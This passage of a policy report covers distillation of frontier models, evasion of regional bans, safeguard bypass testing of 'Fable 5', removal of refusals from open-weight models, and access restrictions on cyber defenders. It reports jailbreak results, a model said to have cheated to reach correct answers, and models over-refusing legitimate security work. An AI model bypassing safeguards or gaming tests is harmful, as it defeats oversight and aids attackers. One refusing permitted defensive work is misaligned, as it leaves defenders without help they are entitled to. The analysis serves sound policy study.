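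The US government made its own accusations on 8 September. In a joint advisory, the NSA, the FBI and CISA alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies also alleged that Moonshot had used answers from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 had launched with classifiers against distillation. If the agencies are right, those classifiers did not stop Moonshot from getting useful training data.

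The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but gave no direct evidence that it had ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The agencies recommended that AI companies share more information and quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation. The secrecy makes it harder for distillers to notice and switch accounts. But a customer who is wrongly suspected also gets worse answers and has no way to know.

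### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

The US agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. In a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

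Chinese companies have a financial reason to buy answers from a stronger model, which is much cheaper than matching its developer's spending on computing. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing than MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Distillation also doesn't always take millions of exchanges. In a November 2024 paper found by Reuters, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's models. OpenAI could hardly have spotted a project that small from its volume alone. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

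Some AI researchers think Washington exaggerates the effect of distillation. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models give a new model a good start in learning to reason, but doesn't believe that Chinese progress would stop or slow substantially without them. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open-weight models, urges policymakers to be cautious about targeting distillation and warns that careless talk could make people see a common research method as close to a crime. Even Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who accused China of "industrial-scale" copying in April, argued that distilled models might not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

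The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copied answers helped. To measure that, a company would have to train the same model with and without them and compare the results, and none of the accused companies appears to have published such a test for its leading models. Both sides also have interests at stake. Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China and uses the campaigns to argue for them, while Chinese developers want credit for their own work. The evidence best supports the view that distillation is a substantial cause of Chinese progress, but one among several.

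Even a partial copy can increase the risk of misuse, because skill at coding and long tasks also helps with hacking, and Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to inherit the original's safeguards. The published accounts describe copying from models that Anthropic sold to the public. None describes a company distilling Mythos, so the restriction on that model may have prevented distillation.

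### How far regional bans hold

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on sales in China to companies controlled from there, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* gives distillation and military use as reasons. Ant Financial and other large companies still reportedly reached Claude through cloud providers and overseas subsidiaries, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Osawa, in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, wrote that Anthropic had "quietly flourished in China" because businesses there got around its rules.

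In June 2026 WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reported that Anthropic's ban on access from China had often failed. Chinese social media filled with users' impressions of Fable 5 as soon as it launched. An Anthropic spokesperson told WIRED that the company uses identity verification and other detection systems, and works to disrupt the networks that resell Claude. The company does catch many people, since Chinese users frequently complain about losing their accounts without warning.

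Resale prices also suggest that the ban is weak. Resellers in China charge as little as 10% of the official price for access to Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. If the ban had made Claude scarce there, resale prices should be above the official price. Resellers can charge so little partly because they use stolen credentials, as Storm-2139 did, and partly because some of them cheat their customers by supplying a different model.

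Unofficial resellers seem to commonly supply a different AI model from the one they advertise. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 models from three of these resellers. Eleven failed a check comparing their answers with those of the advertised model, and another three differed substantially. One Google model scored about 84% on a medical test through the official service but about 37% through the resellers.

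The study covered OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models, so the rate could be different for Claude. But it suggests that some people who think they have evaded a ban are getting a much weaker model. The measured harmfulness of the resellers' answers varied by service, from slightly below the official model's to nearly twice as high.

The ban therefore makes Claude riskier and less dependable to use in China, but it doesn't stop determined users from getting it. A buyer in Shanghai who gets the genuine Fable 5 faces the same classifiers as a customer in Ohio. The ban's main failure is that it doesn't prevent distillation, or any other harm that depends on who the user is rather than on the content of a single request.

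### Tests of Fable 5's safeguards

In other failures, people with legitimate access to a model used a jailbreak, or bypass, to get it to do something its safeguards should have blocked. A universal bypass, which works on a wide range of prohibited requests, is far more dangerous than a narrow one, which unlocks only one kind of task.

Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for both. They found no universal bypass in over 1,000 hours, as Claims Journal reported. SC Media gives more detail on this and other tests:

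| Tester | What they tested | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Fable 5's safeguards | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | Two narrow bypasses, on simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5's safeguards | 2,000 submissions | None |
| 10a Labs | An older model with Fable's safeguards | 20 hours | Could not get it to create ransomware |
| Trajectory Labs | An older model with an earlier version of the safeguards | Five days | Got it to exploit a flaw in Firefox |
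| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | The final launch version | About two days | A bypass for single requests within hours, then for some harmful steps in longer tasks, but no complete long attack |

The bounty figure is less reassuring than it sounds. It averages about 100 attempts an hour, so many were probably quick or automated. AISI, a government body with specialist testers, got further in a few hours. It warned that its results were interim and that the time it took doesn't measure how strong the safeguards are. Still, a few days of work by skilled people probably reveals more than a thousand hours of work by a mixed crowd would.

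### The weakness that Amazon reported

Within three days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The Commerce Department's response took Fable offline.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which Fable normally blocked as a precaution.

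Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said the company was not paying her. She told The Atlantic that the report showed "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The administration disagreed, citing a "highly credible trusted partner" as its source. On 26 June, CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, still described the severity as contested. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or from someone it chose to consult.

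Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, according to Anthropic. If so, CAISI disagreed with another part of the department, which had restricted the model because of the old safeguards.

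Besides the Amazon report, an AI hacker claimed a bypass shortly after launch, but Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The testing group 0DIN tried bypasses it already knew on Fable 5's first day, and 11 worked, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7, according to Hall (2026), *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*. The 11 is a minimum because the suspension cut the test short. This is a large improvement in two generations, but an attacker needs only one bypass that works for the task at hand.

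### How long safeguards hold against skilled testers

Specialists have broken strong safeguards. US and UK government testers found a universal bypass for an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company redesigned them instead of fixing only that weakness. In February 2026 the UK's AISI announced an automated technique that could produce universal bypasses against the best-defended systems.

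In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that testers had broken the safeguards on every system they tried, but the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. More capable models weren't consistently harder to break. The improvement came mainly from developers' work on safeguards, so a company that neglects this work could release a very capable model that is easy to misuse.

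Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses of its safeguards. The practical aim is to make bypasses hard to find and limit what they unlock. In July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how serious a bypass is, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating depends on how far the bypass takes attackers beyond tools they already have, how many tasks it works for, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it.

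The first test matters most because a bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, whatever else it does. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but it would score 0 today because any scanner can find the flaw. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would also score 0.

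A shared scale could help a government decide when a bypass justifies taking a model offline. But this one is a draft by a company whose own models would be graded on it, and the scores depend on judgments about what attackers can already do. Each bypass is also scored relative to other available models, so as those models improve, the same behaviour from Fable 5 will get a lower score, even if the total danger to the public has grown.

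### Which rules now address these failures

| Failure | What mainly failed | Who found it | Rules or policies that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved use of Mythos Preview | A supplier's controls | Journalists made it public | EU duty to protect the model; reported US limits on access during pre-release review |
| Distillation, resale and evasion of regional bans | Identity checks | Anthropic and US agencies | Identity checks on suspicious accounts; OpenAI's approval of intermediaries |
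| Bypasses of Fable 5 | The model's safeguards | Amazon, AISI and other testers | EU duties to test models and reduce risks; Anthropic's voluntary commitments |

The rules are least suited to the supplier failure. Anthropic now limits the number of users in its higher cyber tiers and asks for background checks, but those conditions apply to customers, and it has not said whether its own contractors must meet them. It is unclear whether SB 53's requirement that companies disclose how they protect their model weights would have helped, because nobody has reported that the group took the weights. The EU's duty to protect a model against attack is broader and might cover a contractor's systems, but the Commission could not enforce it in April.

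Stricter identity checks would help most against false accounts, but companies apply them mainly to the cyber tiers. Hardware keys make it harder to take over an approved account, but the distillation campaigns used accounts that didn't need approval for those tiers. Extending the checks to everyone would inconvenience many legitimate users. If Anthropic had 100 million accounts and 25,000 were false, it would have to check 4,000 accounts for every false one. Some false accounts would still pass, because a reseller can pay real people to verify them.

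Identity checks don't fix weaknesses in the model. Amazon was a launch partner for Project Glasswing, so Anthropic knew who it was dealing with. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses. Those promises are voluntary unless Anthropic adds them to its published safety framework. The EU requires adversarial testing and can demand stronger safeguards, but neither the EU nor any US state has set a minimum for the time or effort it must take a skilled tester to bypass them.

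## Models that anyone can download

When Amazon reported a weakness in Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to every user. The Chinese company Z.ai can't do that for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model it released in August 2026. Anyone who downloaded the weights can keep running the same copy for years, and Z.ai can't change or withdraw it.

### What stops working once the weights are public

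Z.ai told Baptista and Chen that it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run on the computers that serve the model, so they cover only people who use Z.ai's own service. When someone downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere, the training is the only one of these safeguards that still applies.

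Z.ai also briefly had something like an access tier. At first, only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the weights under the MIT licence two weeks later. That licence lets anyone use, alter and pass on the model for any purpose. Writing ransomware with a private copy may be a crime, but it doesn't break Z.ai's terms.

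Users of a private copy don't have to sign in, so identity checks don't apply to them either. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the loss of these controls as permanent.

Hardware is a partial obstacle. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up about 320 gigabytes at one byte each, or ten times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. Many users would so need to rent computers from a cloud company, which could close their accounts. But cloud companies don't normally inspect what their customers run, and the hardware obstacle shrinks with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards reach the performance of frontier models within a year.

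### How easily the refusals come off

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of prohibited requests. Anyone with the weights can train it further on examples that teach it to comply. AISI writes that refusal training is often easy to reverse this way.

Removing a model's protections takes very little training compared with building the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much extra training on dangerous biology it took to defeat various protections. The paper's own method withstood 300 million tokens, more than ten times as many as existing protections added after the main training. Large models are trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, so even 300 million is only about 0.003% of that amount.

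Downloadable models often have few safeguards to remove. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to carry out thirteen simulated attacks, and it refused none of them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI had found the same with the earlier GLM-5.2, on dual-use biology as well as hacking.

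In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They were writing for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the other tests support this finding.

### How far behind the frontier these models are

On general ability, the best open-weight model is about three months behind publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that combines many tests and keeps the same scale over time. It measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro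 was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap in cybersecurity looks wider. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on a separate Epoch AI index of hacking skills. The top open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Part of the difference comes from timing, because Barry published before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The tests also differ: the cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, mostly about building exploits (Ho 2026, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*), and some of them are not in Epoch's general index (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). But Epoch's general index showed an average gap of four months in May, so the cyber gap was wider even when the same organisation calculated both.

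Results from other tests differ. In July, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks, so it was less far behind closed models on cyber tasks than overall.

The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. A developer can train a model for a public test, deliberately or not. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, the model's memory of code it had already seen contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined.

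All these comparisons measure the lag from the day a closed model came out. As Raschka notes, the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the lag behind the best private models is probably longer.

### When a restricted capability becomes downloadable

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If downloadable models remain six to seven months behind in cyber capability, an equivalent should appear between 7 October and 7 November.

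Moonshot planned to release the weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 was weaker than the best American models in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

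GLM-5.3 came closer in August. Fasano and colleagues compared its ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview, which had been announced less than five months earlier. In Irregular's less dramatic results, GLM-5.3 completed three of the thirteen scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

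In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a later Mythos model, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 211 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, three days before the end of the predicted period.

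| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Kind of test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Attacks on three newer simulated networks | About 5 months |
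| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | General ability | 64 days |

The forecast worked fairly well for attacks on simulated networks. But the same delay does not apply to every dangerous capability, and an average can hide a large gap in one skill. When Kimi K3 came out, it scored 32% on a test of exploit building, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, though it did not manage the most serious step, running an attacker's own code on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models managed it in 20 of the 41 on average. On a different test, finding known flaws, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which would mean there was no delay for that skill.

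Progress also comes in jumps. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's cyber index, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Open-weight models may take longer than usual to match a model that far ahead. In July AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat that spring's jumps. The delay also depends on a few companies' willingness to publish their best models, and it would grow quickly if Moonshot and Z.ai stopped.

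Anyone who has to prepare for these capabilities should therefore plan for the early end of the range. The people who run a hospital's network could lose a lot if an equivalent of Mythos Preview arrives two months earlier than they expected, and little if it arrives late. If they had planned for the early end of AISI's range of four to seven months, counted from 7 April, they would have expected it in early August, roughly when GLM-5.3 appeared.

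### Which laws still apply

The user's liability is the same, but no AI company has a record of the conversation, so investigators would have to find one on the suspect's own computer.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that releases a model with a free and open-source licence doesn't have to supply most of the technical documentation that Article 53 requires. That exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must then also meet all the obligations in Article 55. The Act's preamble lists direct download as one way of putting a model on the European market, so a Chinese company can't avoid these obligations just by publishing a file instead of running a service.

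Legal limits on downloadable models are hard to enforce. The European Commission can order a company to recall a model, but the company can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Someone who removes a model's refusals probably won't take on the developer's legal duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

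California's SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. Amazon's revenue is well above the law's threshold, so if training Ergo took more than 10^26 operations, the company must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law doesn't forbid open release. It would also be hard to enforce against a developer with no business in the state.

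China's rules on generative AI exclude companies that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. Moonshot must therefore follow them when it runs its chatbot for people in China, but they don't require it to check who downloads its Kimi models abroad. The Chinese government could still restrict such releases through its controls on technology exports or by telling the companies to stop.

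US export law mostly stops applying once a model is published. The regulations don't cover technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction, and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule also left out published weights. A letter like the one Anthropic received would have no effect on copies already in circulation. Commerce might try to stop an American developer before it published, although the developer could argue in court that this violated its freedom of speech. The department has much less power over a model that a Chinese company built and published. In January 2025 it put Zhipu (now Z.ai) on its list of companies that can't receive American technology without a licence, but the company still released GLM-5.3 nineteen months later.

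The White House's voluntary framework doesn't help either, since it excludes open-weight models.

### What hosting sites can do

Most people download models from a few websites. The best known is Hugging Face, an American company. A developer that publishes there can ask users to log in, share their contact details and wait for approval. The site can also remove models that break its content rules. These controls can slow down a casual user, but anyone who has downloaded a model can upload it somewhere else.

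Image generators banned from one site have reappeared on another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing these models, banned those that imitate real people. Two months later 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025) that users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Deleting a model from a popular site still makes it harder to find, which would hinder a teenager trying to make fake nude images of a classmate but hardly a state-backed hacking group.

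### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on data filtered to remove documents about dual-use biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and performed as well as the others on unrelated subjects. The dangerous knowledge was also much harder to bring out with further training, because it was missing rather than suppressed.

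Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data gives limited protection. The model can still use that information if someone supplies it in a document, and a group with enough dangerous text and expertise can train the model on it. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, studied Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Further training on viral genomes restored some of the missing ability.

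These models are also small by 2026 standards. A much larger one might infer some of the filtered-out material from the ordinary biology that the developer wants to keep.

Filtering training data is a poor way to prevent hacking, because a model learns to find flaws in software largely by learning to write and repair it. Removing everything useful to a hacker would ruin the model as a programming assistant. Filtering is most promising for biology, where knowledge of a particular pathogen is confined to a limited number of documents. It only works if the developer decides to use it before training begins.

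### Faster software patching

The other way to reduce the danger is to protect potential targets, which in cybersecurity mostly means fixing flaws before attackers can use them. Fasano and colleagues write that Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start and that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But a hospital that uses flawed software remains exposed until someone writes a fix and the hospital installs it.

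*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes the browser, publishes the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches its 200 million users. The researchers gave the model fixes that were public but not yet installed, and it used them to work out the original flaws. The attacks would have let an attacker read files and steal saved passwords just by getting a user to open a web page.

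No access tier would have prevented this, because the researchers used a model anyone can download. Mozilla could give attackers less time by delivering updates sooner after publishing the fixes, or by publishing the code later. But a rushed update can break the software, and the owner of a power station can't restart its control systems every week to install updates.

In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets this as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep the capabilities behind such attacks away from attackers. By October a wave of critical flaws was already straining incident responders. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes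 this strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people were trying to repair the internet's software, and predicts that the number of newly found flaws will keep rising for a long time.

### Screening DNA orders

The human body can't be patched like software, so biological defences have to work differently. Someone who wants to build a virus needs physical material as well as instructions, and one way to get it is to order synthetic DNA. A supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the buyer has a legitimate use for it. The supplier can do this without knowing whether the buyer used an AI model, or which one.

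Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders voluntarily. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, no US law required every supplier to screen its orders, so a buyer spending private money could look for one that didn't. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill early that year to make screening compulsory. The UK's 2024 guidance is voluntary, and the European Commission proposed mandatory checks in December 2025 as part of a new law on biotechnology.

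*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that suppliers' screening software often failed to recognise them. After the researchers worked with the software's makers on an update, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A determined person might still get one of the other 3%, or find a supplier that hadn't installed the update.

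### Whether to restrict open release

The main reason to restrict open release is that nobody can reverse it. *Red Lines* (2026), from CNAS, calls advanced Chinese AI a "serious and growing threat" to US national security, and most of the systems it refers to have open weights.

Open models also have large benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and nobody can cut off its access, as happened to the businesses that lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June. AISI adds that some safety research is only possible with access to the weights. Z.ai argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software should have strong defensive tools too. These groups have the most difficulty getting into the higher access tiers.

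Downloadable models can also be cheaper to use. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices let defenders check far more software for the same money, but they also reduce attackers' costs.

Companies have a commercial interest in this argument. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and they lose customers when a free one is nearly as good. Moonshot has commercial reasons for openness. It stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Krywko (2026) in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines and distribute it much more widely than Moonshot could.

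A ban that covered only American developers would currently achieve little, because it would remove Ergo, which is about six months behind the frontier, but leave Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind. An agreement that included China could achieve much more, but the two governments are openly disputing distillation, one of the ways Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier.

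The case for restricting downloadable models is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Defenders can use a downloadable model to find and fix the same flaws attackers are looking for, whereas a better understanding of a virus may not produce a vaccine for months or years. A developer can also filter out much of the dangerous biology without making the model less useful to most people. A narrow rule on testing and filtering for biological risks is therefore easier to justify than a general ban.

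For hacking, a longer delay before publication might be more realistic. Z.ai gave its partners two weeks with GLM-5.3, which is enough time to find many flaws but rarely enough for every hospital and power company to install the fixes.

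## What restrictions cost legitimate users

Access restrictions also keep models from people who would use them to repair software. Some lose an afternoon when a request is blocked, while others, including government agencies, have waited months for access.

### Refusals of legitimate work

Many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. Axios gives no figure, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to publish the most useful one, the share of legitimate security requests it blocks. In OpenAI's test, its public model refused nearly every advanced request, so a penetration tester without special access would have found it of little use for advanced work.

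Legitimate users can still be blocked after they are approved. Anthropic warns members of its Cyber Verification Program that classifiers may block work their tier allows, and OpenAI gives approved Daybreak users a similar warning.

A tester whose request is refused can often do the task another way and lose only some time, which someone responding to a break-in may not have.

### Waiting for approval

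Approval can be quick. AppSec Santa describes a security researcher whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked one morning and the company approved about three hours later. The newsletter calls the block right. It also reports that early approvals seemed to go to people with public work tied to a specific organisation, such as conference talks or credit for finding flaws, which a talented newcomer may not have.

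Applicants for the higher tiers wait longer. Anthropic's two-week target for Red Team Access has slipped because of high demand, and it sets no target for Specialized Access. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud platform wait about five more business days after approval. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier can use it in the meantime, but the lower tier doesn't help much with a penetration test.

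Individuals can't get Red Team Access. OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and, according to its help page, can't approve accounts where the programme is unavailable.

In October, Anthropic set out its reasons for turning organisations away. It considers the applicant's legal environment, whether someone could divert the capabilities, and whether someone could compel the applicant to share access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but a hospital's security team can't change its country's laws, and the criteria don't list the countries whose laws are a problem.

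### What a rejected applicant can do

OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain which check the applicant failed. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a researcher at a large company wrote that OpenAI kept rejecting them, although it had approved a colleague on the same team and Anthropic had verified them instantly. Support replied that the process "does not support retries or appeals". According to OpenAI's current help page, applicants can try again if the system offers another attempt.

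Another user lost access in July because a paid plan had lapsed. According to the user's post, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, buying a new plan didn't restore access. OpenAI had emailed instructions to contact support about errors, but support said it couldn't override the result. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a self-described certified bug bounty hunter, reports repeatedly failing the identity check.

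These support forum threads show that an honest applicant who runs into a technical fault may find nobody able to correct it. They can't be used to estimate how common wrongful rejections are, because people rarely post on a support forum when everything works.

Anthropic advises rejected applicants to reapply with stronger evidence. Its instructions include no separate appeal process, and the company reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion".

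The companies have a reason not to explain rejections in detail, because the explanation would help an impostor pass the next time. But a second reviewer could correct a mistaken rejection without telling the applicant anything about the checks.

### CISA's wait for Mythos Preview

CISA, the agency that helps protect US banks, power plants and government networks, was not among the first organisations to get Mythos Preview, Axios reported on 21 April. By then the NSA was already using the model and the Commerce Department was reportedly testing it. Bloomberg reported the same day that an unapproved group had been using it since launch. Tech Brew covered both reports in *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*.

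Anthropic may not have been the main cause of the delay. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company had been briefing CISA about the model. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director told Congress that resources were tighter than he would like. On 10 June, Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) reported that technology leaders at several agencies had also complained that the White House had given them no clear direction on how to get or use the model.

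CISA got full access to Mythos Preview about two months after the launch, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). By July it was reportedly using Mythos to look for flaws in government code (Reuters, cited in Asokan, *US National Cybersecurity Agency Using Anthropic’s Mythos For Bug Hunting*, 2026).

The NSA's access was less secure than it had looked in April. According to DiMolfetta (2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*), parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits.

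### Access for US allies

Some allies got access early. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the UK's AISI for testing in April, and in June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited longer. Anthropic promised it Mythos 5 in June but provided access only in September, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The US export order could explain less than three weeks of the delay. By September Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still couldn't use. OpenAI had already given ENISA another advanced model, GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

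| Body | Access in spring or early summer 2026 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | None in April | Mythos Preview since June; reportedly scanning government code in July |
| NSA | Using Mythos Preview in April | Parts lost Mythos 5 in June; unclear whether they regained it |
| UK AISI | GPT-5.4-Cyber in April | Compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 in December |
| ENISA | Promised Mythos 5 in June | Testing Mythos 5 since September; unclear whether it has a newer version |
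| Foreign customers of Fable 5 | Lost access on 12 June | Access restored in July |

Allied organisations that want Specialized Access now depend on the US government as well as Anthropic. Anthropic is working with US officials to make more foreign organisations eligible.

### What the June shutdown meant abroad

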